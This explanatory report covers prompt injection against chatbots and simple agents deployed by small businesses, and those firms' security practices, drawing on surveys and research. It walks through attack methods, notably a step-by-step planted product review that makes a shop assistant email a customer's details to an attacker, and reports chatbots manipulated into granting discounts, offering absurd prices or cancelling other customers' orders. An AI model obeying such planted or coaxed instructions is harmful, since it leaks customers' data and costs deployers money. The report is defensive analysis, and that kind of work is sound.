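# Security practices of small organisations that deploy language model features

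## What small organisations build with language models, and how those features are manipulated

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and the companies behind them also sell access to the models themselves, so a business with no AI staff can put one behind the chat window on its website. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) searched a public archive of web pages for traces of 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made add-ons that connect a website to a commercial model. It found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 by April 2025. The study covered plugins and left out costlier enterprise systems because many small businesses use plugins.

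A stranger can change what a language model feature does by sending it a message in ordinary language, or by writing text that the feature will process later. Older website software did not have this weakness.

Here, a small organisation is a business or charity with fewer than 50 staff, and a micro organisation has fewer than 10. A language model feature is any part of a product, website or internal system whose behaviour depends on a model's output. The deployer is the organisation that puts the feature into use, and the supplier provides the model. An employee who pastes a letter into ChatGPT is using AI, but the employer has not deployed anything. *Joint Guidance* (2026), which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with Australian partners for small businesses, covers everyday use of applications like ChatGPT and already lists manipulation of AI outputs among the key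 risks. A deployed feature adds to that risk because outsiders can reach it.

Small organisations typically use language models to build question-answering services. In *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a platform they built at RMIT University in Melbourne that lets small firms set up a support chatbot without writing code. The small firms they had talked to had no developers of their own and could not afford large cloud bills. They designed the platform for retailers, service providers, training companies and consultancies, whose customers ask about products, orders and policies and whose staff want answers from internal documents. One user, the online retailer All Table Sports Australia, uploaded its product descriptions, policy documents and old support material, and the chatbot answered from those.

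### Three ways to add a feature, and who controls what

An organisation can buy a ready-made chatbot, write software that calls a model, or run an agent. These options differ in who controls the model, its instructions, the data it can access and its permissions.

The vendor of a ready-made chatbot runs the software, holds the account with the model's supplier and charges the organisation a periodic fee. The organisation configures the chatbot through a dashboard, where it either writes the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model before every conversation, or accepts the vendor's template. Kaya and colleagues extracted the system prompts of 219 live chatbots and found that 76% were minor variations on a template. The organisation also chooses which web pages the vendor's scraper copies and which tools to switch on. Tools are functions the model can call, such as looking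 up an order or sending an email. The most popular plugin in the study introduced tools in February 2025. By April, 144 of the chatbots running on it had at least one tool active, mostly for web search and appointment booking, and 42 had custom functions such as order tracking.

Some plugins, including those for the website software WordPress, use the site owner's account with the model's supplier instead of the vendor's. The owner opens the account and pastes its access key into the plugin, which is self-hosted, meaning it runs on the organisation's own server or hosting account. This setup is cheaper to start and easier to neglect. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 sites by hand and found 37 where a chatbot appeared on the page but did not work. Thirty of those used the owner's key, and 13 of the 30 had run out of OpenAI credit.

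The second route is to call the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A developer writes software that sends text to the supplier's model and receives text back. Usually the software also does retrieval, which means it splits the organisation's documents into passages, stores them in a searchable index, and adds the passages closest to each question to the model's input. The supplier still trains the model and decides when to retire a version. The deployer decides everything else, including which documents enter the index and what happens to the answer. If the software only displays the answer, the feature can only produce text, but that text can still disclose whatever is in the index or promise a refund.

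An agent goes further by choosing and carrying out a series of tool calls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a language model joined to tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning process. The agencies hold that an agent's privileges, meaning what its accounts let it read and change, determine how much risk it brings. One of their examples is a calendar assistant that can open everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs is called excessive agency.

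| | Ready-made chatbot | API with retrieval | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier trains it; vendor decides which ones to offer | Supplier trains it; deployer picks the version | Supplier trains it; deployer picks the version |
| Instructions | Deployer, often from a template; vendor's software assembles the input | Deployer | Deployer sets the task; the model's output determines the steps |
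| Data | Deployer picks the sources; vendor collects and stores them | Deployer | Deployer, plus whatever the tools return |
| Permissions | Deployer switches on tools that the vendor offers | Few or none | Deployer, through the accounts and keys it hands over |

In every column, the deployer decides the permissions. The supplier cannot know that a particular shop never gives discounts, or that its order records contain home addresses.

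So far, legal responsibility has also fallen on the deployer, at least in the one decision that commentators keep citing. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal essay by Hinojosa, recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Nobody had manipulated the chatbot, and the tribunal's decision does not settle the law elsewhere.

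The running example is an invented online shop with twelve staff. Its assistant answers questions using the product pages and their customer reviews, looks up orders, and emails customers a transcript of the chat when they ask for one. The model's output determines when the lookup and email tools run, so the assistant counts as a simple agent.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Each time a customer sends a message, the shop's software assembles a single input for the model. The standing instructions come first, then the conversation so far, any retrieved passages, and the new message. The model produces either a reply or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there. Prompt injection is text anywhere in that input that makes the model act against the deployer's intentions.

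In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the manipulative text to the model, which takes no technical skill. In February 2026 the owner of a small UK business asked for legal advice on Reddit after a customer had spent about an hour talking the company's chatbot into a discount. The chatbot was meant to help visitors navigate the site, and according to the news site dev.ua it could also register orders and collect contact details. The customer got 25% off, then bargained up to 80%, and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments field. The owner moved to cancel the order, and the customer threatened to sue.

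The owner's post is the only source for the story, so some details may be wrong. According to the owner, the damage was limited because the chatbot could not create a working code, so the business faced a dispute with a customer instead of an automatic loss of thousands of pounds. The Decoder reported a similar earlier case in the United States, in which visitors to a Chevrolet dealership's website, some posing as the manager, got its chatbot to offer a new car for one dollar and confirm that the offer was legally binding.

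In a direct attack on the twelve-person shop, a visitor might open the chat, pose as a colleague from the warehouse and ask about someone else's order. If that fails, the visitor can rephrase the request and try again as often as needed. Eventually the model may call the order lookup with the number the visitor supplied, and the lookup returns a name, an address and a list of goods. The visitor can then ask for a transcript by email. The attack requires no break-in, because the lookup runs under the shop's own credentials, which can open any order, and receives no information about who is asking.

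In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads, and may never use the feature themselves. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it, and the model follows the instruction even though the recruiter supplied the CV only as material to assess.

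A shop's equivalent of the CV is the customer review. Kaya and colleagues picked 100 e-commerce sites at random, all with working chatbots from the same popular plugin. Reviews or comments appeared on the product pages of 36. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and 13 gave details that could only have come from reviews. The true number is probably higher, since the team put no more than five questions to each chatbot and several declined to discuss customers. These 13 shops had not suffered an attack, as far as anyone knows. They had left open the route that an attack would take, which on the twelve-person shop would look like this:

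1. The attacker posts a product review. Most of it reads like any other review, but part of it addresses the assistant instead of shoppers.
2. At the next update, the shop's software copies the text of the page and stores the review in the index beside the product description.
3. Days later a real customer asks the assistant where her parcel is. The lookup returns her order, and her details become part of the conversation.
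4. She asks a question about the product. Retrieval fetches the closest passages, and the planted review is one of them.
5. The model's continuation follows the planted text and calls the email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. The transcript goes out with her details in it, while she sees a normal answer to her question.

The attack works only if one conversation includes a stranger's text, private data and a tool that can send data out. If the email tool could send only to the address already on the order, the same review could do far less harm.

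The planted text also stays in place until someone deletes it, and it can affect the answer to every customer whose question brings it up. Finding it may be hard. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues tested, 15 scraped outsiders' text along with the site's own, and 13 of those 15 kept no record in the owner's dashboard of which passages they had retrieved. The owner of such a site would see the customer's question and a strange answer, but not the passages retrieved to produce it.

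*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of indirect attacks led from Microsoft, shows why it is hard to stop these attacks by screening out every passage that gives instructions. A document might contain a line asking the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, the model should treat that line as content to report and should not act on it. If the user has asked the agent to carry out what the document says, the same line is a legitimate request. Whether a sentence is an attack therefore depends on the user's task and on whom the system ought to trust. Telling the two apart is fairly easy for the twelve-person shop, because no review is ever entitled to instruct the assistant. It is much harder for an assistant that handles incoming email, because customers' emails consist largely of legitimate requests.

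### Jailbreaks and ordinary software flaws

Kaya and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection, terms often used interchangeably, by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves two, the supplier and a user who wants to get round the supplier's safeguards, for instance to obtain instructions for something dangerous. Prompt injection involves three: the supplier, the developer who built the application, and an outsider who subverts what the developer intended. The distinction matters to small deployers because a model with excellent protection against jailbreaks can still grant an 80% discount, which the supplier's safety rules don't forbid.

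Ordinary software flaws are a separate problem, although they often appear in the same incident. Suppose the shop's order lookup returns any order to anyone who supplies its number. That is a missing access check, and it would be just as wrong behind a plain web form. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight classic web flaws and concludes that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the weakness itself. The paper also tests five attack scenarios on seven models, using a purpose-built application whose model could be steered into making web requests from the server. The application's architecture made the attack possible, but how often it succeeded varied widely with the choice of model.

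An ordinary software flaw can also make prompt injection more effective. In eight of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, which about 8,000 sites used, the visitor's browser sent the conversation history with each new message, and the software accepted it without checking. An attacker could rewrite the history and, in seven of the eight, add messages that carried the site owner's authority. In the team's experiments, this made attacks three to eight times more effective. The conventional fix is to check that the history is genuine, and the maker of the most widely used plugin released a fix after the researchers contacted them. Attackers can still attempt prompt injection by typing messages as ordinary visitors, which no patch prevents.

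### Why no complete fix exists

The older attack that most resembles this one is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. On a vulnerable website, the text a visitor types into a search box is inserted directly into a database command. A visitor who types the right fragment of SQL changes the command, and the database may return every record it holds. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's text separately as values to fill them. The database has already fixed the command's structure by then, so it treats the text only as a value, whatever the visitor typed.

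David C argues in a post that language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query, which is a rule that the database cannot break. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and only predicts what comes next. Suppliers label the developer's instructions separately from the user's messages and the results of tools, and they train their models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the labels are part of the same stream, and the priority is a tendency instilled by training, so the model may not always follow it.

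The tendency is still useful, but a vendor's software can defeat it. Seven of the plugins in the study by Kaya and colleagues inserted scraped web text, including reviews, under the label reserved for the developer's instructions. When software misused labels in ways like this, injected text triggered unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of trials, compared with 0% to 25% when the software used them properly. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are now out of date. A small organisation that bought one of these plugins would have had little chance of noticing the fault.

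David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix the classic kind, but on this view they can only make a language model harder to trick and limit the damage when a trick works. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk. The post also cites SQL injection as a warning. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when much of the web already relied on databases and few sites had protected themselves.

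Security specialists still consider prompt injection unsolved. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, called it an "unresolved problem" at a London trade conference in June 2026. In August OWASP put it first on its list of risks for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP advises designing systems on the assumption that the boundary around the model's instructions will fail at some point. OpenAI, which supplies language models, has also called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to ITPro.

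Attacks on OpenAI's models now succeed less often. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training a model to attack the company's other models and using the results to harden them. One family of direct attacks that had succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, and across all the automated attacker's direct attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05%. Indirect attacks succeed more often, with average rates of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for the three versions of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

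These are large gains, but a deployer gets them only by running a recent model, and they fall short of the protection a parameterised query provides. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about 78% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). This figure is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent, and a text that has failed once against a model tends to fail again. But attackers can reword their text, and a planted review makes another attempt each time the model reads it, with no further work by the attacker.

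OpenAI also tested its attacking model against a live agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, which is about as close to a small shop as published tests come. The attacking model had a description of the system and a simulated copy to test attacks on, which few attackers of a small shop would have. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The agent had permission to do all of these things.

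## What small organisations do to secure their AI features

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) is the latest round of the UK government's annual survey of cyber security in businesses and charities, and the first to include questions about AI.

The research company Ipsos drew a random sample and interviewed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 registered charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. It weighted the answers to match the make-up of the UK's businesses and charities. Of the businesses, 1,154 had fewer than 10 staff and 507 had 10 to 49. DSIT points out in its technical notes that cyber security surveys often reach only firms that employ an IT or security professional, which rules out most small firms. This survey included firms without such staff, but excluded sole traders and businesses with no IT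 or online presence.

### How many have security practices for AI

Twenty-one percent of businesses had adopted some AI tools, including 39% of medium firms (50 to 249 staff) and 45% of large ones. The main report gives no separate rate for firms with fewer than 50 staff, but these make up 97% of UK employers, so their rate works out at about 20%. Among charities, the rate was 18%. Another 10% of businesses were adopting AI or actively considering it, and 45% said it was not relevant to them. Rates elsewhere can be higher. *SME-TEAM* (Sarker, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) quotes Australian figures of 33% for businesses with up to four staff and 40% for those with 5 to 19.

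Ipsos then asked the businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI whether they had specific cyber security practices or processes to manage its risks. Of these, 24% said yes, 38% said "we may implement these in the next 12 months", and 31% said no and had no plans for any. DSIT describes the 38% as planning to introduce such practices, which is stronger than the answer they chose. Charities answered similarly, with 27% saying yes, 37% maybe and 28% no.

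The group includes firms that were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet, so the rate among actual users could be higher than 24%, but not by much. The firms that said yes amount to about 7% of all businesses, and even if all of them had already adopted AI, they would make up only about 35% of adopters. So roughly two-thirds or more of the businesses using AI had no AI-specific practices that the person in charge of security knew about.

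The main report doesn't break the 24% down by size either. Medium and large firms are only about 3% of employers, which limits their effect on the figure. If all of them were in the group, the rate among smaller firms would be between about 16%, if all the larger firms had practices in place, and about 27%, if none did. Sampling error adds roughly four percentage points either way.

These answers are now a year old. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) is running the next round, the *Cyber security breaches survey* for 2026/2027, which may show how many of the undecided firms later acted.

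### Staff use and deployed features

The survey counts AI use of any kind and does not single out customer-facing features. According to the questionnaire DSIT published, interviewers told respondents that the use "could be at any level and for any task", and could prompt them with examples such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. A firm whose bookkeeper drafts letters in ChatGPT therefore counts as an adopter, as does the twelve-person shop whose AI assistant can look up orders and send emails.

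The question about security practices is just as broad. A firm could answer yes because it bans staff from pasting customer details into ChatGPT, but that rule would not stop a planted review from taking over the shop's assistant. An owner who had limited the assistant's email tool to the address on the order might answer no, thinking of this strong protection as ordinary set-up. DSIT also warns that organisations may give answers that flatter them. The 24% is best read as the share of firms that have considered AI security at all, and is a poor guide to how many have protected a chatbot or an agent.

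Most adopters probably had no such feature to protect. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* reports on a separate telephone survey, from February to May 2025, of 3,500 businesses with at least five staff. Overall, 16% of businesses and 14% of micro businesses used AI. Of the users, 85% had tools for processing or generating text, but only 7% had agents, or about 1% of all the businesses. Few had developed anything in-house. Agents are probably more common now.

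The same survey asked how closely people checked the AI's output. Two-thirds of users reported significant checking and only 2% reported none. Those answers fit firms whose staff use AI to draft documents, because somebody reads the draft before it goes out. A website chatbot replies to customers immediately, so if many of these firms relied mainly on public chatbots, more than 2% would probably have reported no checking. However, a firm with several uses of AI may have given one answer for all of them.

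Ipsos held 44 longer interviews for the breaches survey, six of them with businesses that had fewer than 50 staff. One small firm in the utilities or production sector said it was in no hurry to adopt AI and that its only AI was a website chatbot, which it called "very restricted. It's like talking to our website."

Restricting a chatbot is a sound approach, and one that can only repeat public pages has little to leak. But it is unclear from the remark what the firm had restricted. It might have switched off every tool, or only told the chatbot to stay on the subject. A website can also contain customer reviews, so someone "talking to our website" may receive text that outsiders posted there.

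For the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (DSIT, 2024), IFF Research interviewed 350 businesses that used AI or planned to, in January and February 2024. Of these, 246 had fewer than 50 staff. Among the 239 current users, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI, 13% were unsure, and about 40% had some.

The 2025 figure of 24% does not show that practice got worse after 2024. The 2024 figure covers only current users, while the 2025 figure includes firms still deciding whether to use AI. The 2024 sample also deliberately included a large share of medium and large firms, came from selected sectors, and was too small for DSIT to weight. Among users alone, the 2025 figure could be as high as 35%, and the difference in samples could easily explain the remaining gap.

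The 2024 survey also asked firms why they had no such practices. Fourteen per cent said they had not considered it or did not know enough about it, and another 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive. The second reason may be a good one for a firm that uses AI to write advertisements, but it would not be for the shop, because its assistant can open every customer's order.

### Who does the security work

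Ipsos asked each organisation for the person most responsible for cyber security and recorded that person's job. In micro businesses, only 3% of these people held an IT role. Most were running the business as chief executives (22%), owners (16%) or other senior managers (18%). In firms with 10 to 49 staff, the most common job was general or office manager (26%), and IT roles were again very rare. In 35% of charities, the person was a trustee. In large firms, 39% of these people were IT directors, managers or technicians.

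The table gives figures from DSIT on what businesses of each size had in place.

| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Staff training or awareness session in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Formal policy covering cyber security risks | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Formal review of risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

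Small firms make up for their lack of specialists mainly by paying an outside company. The share of micro businesses doing this rose from 39% to 44% in a year. The chief executive of one small business told interviewers that the IT provider had the final say on security. Firms without a provider may have no specialist to ask. The owner of one micro business asked family members, including grandchildren, but found their advice too in-depth to follow. Only 13% of micro businesses and 17% of small ones had heard of the government's cyber security guides for small businesses.

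The survey did not cover whether outside providers also look after AI features. A provider hired to look after laptops and email accounts may not know about a chatbot that somebody in marketing set up through a vendor's dashboard, or may consider it the vendor's responsibility. A firm can therefore truthfully report that it pays for security even though nobody has checked what its chatbot is allowed to do.

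The shop would most likely discover that its order lookup opens any order for anyone through a careful risk assessment, in which it would list its systems, work out what each could expose and decide what to change. Among firms with 10 to 49 staff, the share that had assessed their cyber security risks in the past year fell from 48% to 41%. The share with a formal policy fell from 59% to 52%, and the share whose business continuity plan covered cyber security fell from 53% to 44%. These falls reversed a rise the year before, and the rate for risk assessments had also been 41% in 2023/2024. Most firms of this size had not assessed their risks that year, even though many were starting to use AI.

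Micro businesses improved on some basic measures over the same period. The share requiring two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, rose from 35% to 43%. Such controls protect part of an AI feature. Two-factor authentication makes it harder for a thief to get into the dashboard where the owner writes the chatbot's instructions and switches on its tools. Installing software updates promptly matters for self-hosted plugins, because the maker's fix has no effect until the site installs it. Only 34% of businesses and 20% of charities had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days.

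Other common controls have a more limited effect. Most businesses (73%) restricted administrator and access rights to particular users, but that question is about people's accounts. The shop could carefully limit each employee's access and still give its assistant access to every order. None of these controls stops prompt injection itself.

Checking suppliers' security is important for AI features. A firm that buys a ready-made chatbot cannot see whether the software gives customer reviews the same authority as the developer's instructions, as some plugins did. The firm can find out only by asking the vendor or having somebody test the product, yet 88% of micro businesses and 78% of small ones reported no formal review of their suppliers' security.

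Businesses that do ask AI companies about security may not know what to ask for. In the 2024 survey, DSIT asked businesses whether they expected AI companies to build specific security requirements or features into their products. Of those that answered, 39% said no and 33% were unsure.

### What the instructions themselves contain

Survey answers depend on what a manager remembers and counts as security. A system prompt is more direct evidence because it is the text a company sends to the model. It is also where a company would put a guard prompt, which is a set of standing instructions telling the model to refuse attempts at manipulation.

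Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, merged four public collections of system prompts, which gave them 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the texts had leaked or been pieced together by outsiders. The vendors include OpenAI, Google, Notion and the makers of many coding assistants, and the study does not sort them by size. The researchers took the longest prompt for each kind of product that a vendor offered and searched the text for five defences:

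- telling the model to keep its instructions secret
- setting out whose instructions take priority
- marking outside text as data only
- telling the model to ignore instructions inside the content it reads
- telling it to refuse jailbreaks

The search found at least one of the five defences in the prompts of 35 of the 62 vendors. Seven vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, combined three or more, and six combined two. Notion relied only on an order of priority and Vercel only on marking data. The prompts of the other 20 had only an instruction to keep the prompt secret. The remaining 27 vendors had none of the five, so the search found no defence beyond secrecy for 47 vendors.

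Secrecy is a weak defence. As Patsakis and colleagues note, the collection consists mostly of leaks, so the instruction to keep the prompt secret often failed. Secrecy also does not prevent most of the harm that a shop should worry about. A customer can bargain for a discount without seeing the prompt, and someone who plants a review can redirect a transcript without seeing it either.

The researchers also used software to sort each paragraph of the prompts by its main purpose. Paragraphs about how to use tools made up 58% of the words, and paragraphs setting boundaries against injection made up 0.2%. The sorting was rough. The software correctly categorised 35 of the 48 paragraphs checked, and it counted each paragraph only under its main purpose, so a warning inside a long passage about tools would not have counted as a boundary. The gap is still too large for such errors to explain.

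A vendor with no guard prompt may still be protected. The search could miss a defence in unusual wording, and some leaked prompts may be incomplete. More importantly, the strongest protections are outside the prompt, in software that limits what each tool can do. Even a prompt full of warnings about injection may belong to an agent that can open everything.

These vendors are professional software developers, and their products were prominent enough for strangers to extract and publish the prompts. An organisation with no developer probably wouldn't write better defences than they did, but it seldom writes its prompt from scratch. Most of the chatbot prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted were light edits of a template, so whether a small site has a guard prompt depends largely on whether its vendor put one in the template. A vendor that improves its template can help thousands of customers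 who have never heard of prompt injection, provided the change also applies to the prompts they have already saved.

Prompts also need upkeep. Patsakis and colleagues found many that contained dates, model names, version numbers and web links, which go out of date, and they recommend that companies track versions and retest a prompt after each change. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its Claude models, and in one series it added or removed an average of about 1,300 words with each release. Small deployers have nobody assigned to this work. Some of the site owners in the study by Kaya and colleagues had left a broken chatbot on the page, and an owner who hasn't noticed a broken chatbot is unlikely to be retesting its prompt.

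## Why small organisations underestimate manipulation

Suppose the owner of the twelve-person shop has never limited what its assistant can do. She may not know that a customer review can carry instructions to a language model. She may know this but think it would almost never happen to a shop like hers. Or she may have a realistic view of the danger but no money, time or developer to deal with it. In all three cases she would tell a survey interviewer that the shop had no security practices for AI, and the assistant would be equally easy to manipulate.

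Small organisations may fail to guard against manipulation because they are unaware of it, underestimate it or lack the means to prevent it, and each problem needs a different remedy. A page of plain advice may be enough for an unaware owner. An owner who has read the advice and dismissed it might need to watch somebody manipulate her own chatbot. Neither would help an owner who already takes the risk seriously but cannot pay for the work. Some owners are also right to do nothing, because their chatbots could do little harm.

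*Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a systematic review of research on cyber security in small and medium-sized firms, distinguishes lack of awareness from low perception. It defines the first as not knowing that a subject exists, and the second as partly understanding it but paying it too little attention. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) cites surveys in which few smaller firms set aside money for cyber security, and takes this as a sign of "widespread misjudgment". But a firm that judged the risk correctly might also have no budget because it had no money, and the same paper lists limited finance among the obstacles.

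The most direct statement about small deployers and prompt injection comes from Xie and colleagues at RMIT University, who observed "limited awareness" of prompt injection and data leakage among the small enterprises they dealt with. The observation was informal, and they do not give the number of enterprises, the questions they asked or how they judged awareness. They also mention tight budgets and a lack of developers, so some of these firms may have lacked both the knowledge and the means to address these risks.

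### Telling the conditions apart

A researcher could tell the three conditions apart by asking each owner three questions in a fixed order and comparing the answers with the results of testing the owner's chatbot.

| | Unawareness | Underestimation | Lack of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What could go wrong with your chatbot?" | Does not mention manipulation | May mention it | Mentions it |
| After a plain description: "How likely is this, and what would it cost you?" | Has no earlier estimate to give | Gives figures well below the measured ones | Gives figures close to the measured ones |
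| "Would you accept a free fix that somebody else installs?" | Probably, once the risk is clear | Often sees no need | Yes |

Interviews that test whether people are aware of manipulation have to start with an open question about risks, because mentioning manipulation makes them aware of it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) describes interviews in this order with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Participants first discussed the problems they could think of themselves. The interviewers then presented five risks specific to language models, reasoning that security experts are not necessarily experts in machine learning and might not have these risks in mind. An office manager at a small charity is even less likely to think of them unprompted.

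Asking people for their reasons also helps. DSIT reports why some businesses did not have cyber insurance, and respondents could give several answers. Thirty-nine per cent were not aware of it, 34% said it was not a budget priority, 19% found it too expensive and 13% saw no need or no relevant risk. These answers concern a product rather than a danger, but they show that people can fail to act for many different reasons. The government's 2024 AI survey also found more than one reason among firms without AI-specific practices.

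Measuring how often manipulation succeeds is the hardest part of showing that an owner underestimates it. A researcher needs the true rate, or at least the result of an authorised attack on that owner's chatbot. No published study appears to have collected small deployers' estimates and compared them with outcomes. The closest evidence is about cyber attacks in general.

For *Mind the Gap* (2025), Chang, Heller and colleagues interviewed 21 decision-makers in Israeli businesses and surveyed another 322, about 82% of them in firms with 6 to 50 staff. They asked how likely it was, on a scale of 1 to 10, that "a business like yours" would be attacked in the coming year. The average answer was 3.4, and 23% answered 1 or 2. The researchers interpret this as a sign that most decision-makers do not feel exposed.

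Whether 3.4 is too low depends on what the respondents meant by an attack. DSIT reports that 43% of UK businesses identified a breach or attack within a year, including phishing emails that did no damage. Only 19% of those businesses, or about 8% of all businesses, suffered a negative outcome such as lost files or stolen money. If Israeli rates are similar and an owner meant a 34% chance, the estimate would be somewhat low for an attempted attack and far too high for a harmful one.

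Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective data on the damage an attack would do to each firm, so they compared each decision-maker with the other respondents. They used a statistical model to predict how severe a loss each decision-maker would expect, given the firm's size, sector and digital assets, and classed the fifth whose expectations fell furthest below the prediction as having low awareness. This method can identify decision-makers who expect smaller losses than their peers do, but it cannot show whether decision-makers as a group expect too little damage, because widespread underestimation would lower the predictions too.

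In the same survey, a quarter of respondents said they were short of budget, staff or time for security. About as many gave the lowest ratings for the likelihood of attack, although some firms may belong to both groups. Because such shortages are so common, inaction does not prove that a firm underestimates the likelihood of attack.

*Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (Cicenaitė, Welsh and Neukirchen, 2026) reports a survey of 130 organisations, 69% of which had fewer than 50 staff. About 70% felt protected to some or a great extent against attacks on their web services, and a similar share felt protected against ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Yet 23% had experienced a security incident in the past year, and 37% never held security audits. The researchers conclude that organisations overestimate their protection.

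The incident figure is weak support for that conclusion. The paper gives only the totals for each question, so the 23% could all be organisations that did not feel protected. The audit figure is stronger support. If 71% felt protected against ransomware and 37% never held audits, at least about 8% felt protected without ever holding an audit, and the true overlap may be much larger. These organisations might still be secure, but they had little basis for their confidence.

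Optimism bias is people's tendency to rate their own chance of misfortune below that of others like them. It may well affect small deployers, but nobody has measured it. A researcher could do so by asking owners about the risk to their own firm and to a similar one, but neither the Israeli nor the Icelandic team reports such a comparison. The more specific explanations below have some evidence, most of it indirect.

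### Trust in the supplier

Many owners may assume that the company behind the model has already dealt with manipulation. The best evidence comes from a DSIT survey question about buying software of any kind, in which 38% of businesses and 31% of charities said security was not a major concern because they bought from established companies. Only 22% of businesses considered security to a large extent, while 20% considered it to some extent and 12% not at all. The main report does not break the 38% down by size, but firms with fewer than 50 staff are so numerous that they dominate the figure.

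In interviews, Chang and colleagues found that participants tended to believe that anything in the cloud was backed up and secure. One participant, whose clients had paid a ransom after an attack, moved her own business to the cloud the same day. She also approved her technician's recommendations by email without understanding them. A restaurant owner said he did not think about cyber risks, because the credit card company insured his payments. *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* also reports that smaller firms perceived less risk when they used cloud services.

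Trusting an established supplier is often sensible. A shop with twelve staff cannot inspect the code of its accounting package, and a large software company has specialists who find and repair flaws. Model suppliers have also made their models much harder to manipulate.

The assumption that the provider handles security fails where the customer controls part of it. Cloud companies publish shared-responsibility models, which set out what the provider and the customer must each protect. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with AI developers, who often leave security to vague instructions in a prompt or to users who cannot fully assess the risks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injection text on live websites, places the ultimate responsibility on agent developers, who choose the model, the tools and how the software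 separates instructions from outside text.

A small deployer may not know which companies it is trusting. A shop owner may feel reassured because her chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, even though a little-known plugin maker decides how the software labels customer reviews. The shop itself, rather than either company, decides whether the assistant may email a transcript to any address.

A buyer may also know about a weakness and accept it. A respondent at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that the company had bought a new customer database even though the respondent had pointed out beforehand that it did not support multi-factor authentication. A survey that recorded only the purchase would not show that someone there understood the risk.

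### Testing with cooperative users

Before switching on a chatbot, an owner will probably ask it about opening hours, delivery and returns. Correct answers show that the chatbot is useful, but not how it responds to somebody who wants it to misbehave. The owner can still easily mistake them for evidence of safety.

No survey appears to cover how small deployers test their chatbots, so the evidence comes from security testing in general. DSIT reports that only 13% of UK businesses had carried out penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break in, and 18% had audited their systems for vulnerabilities. 22% had tested their staff, for instance with mock phishing emails. Some firms therefore already understand the value of simulated attacks and could apply the idea to a chatbot.

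A shop owner without a research team can draw plenty of ordinary test questions from the shop's own records, but has no collection of attacks to test with. When Xie and colleagues evaluated their platform with an online retailer, they took 250 ordinary questions from the retailer's customer support records, but had to adapt 250 attacks from an existing research dataset.

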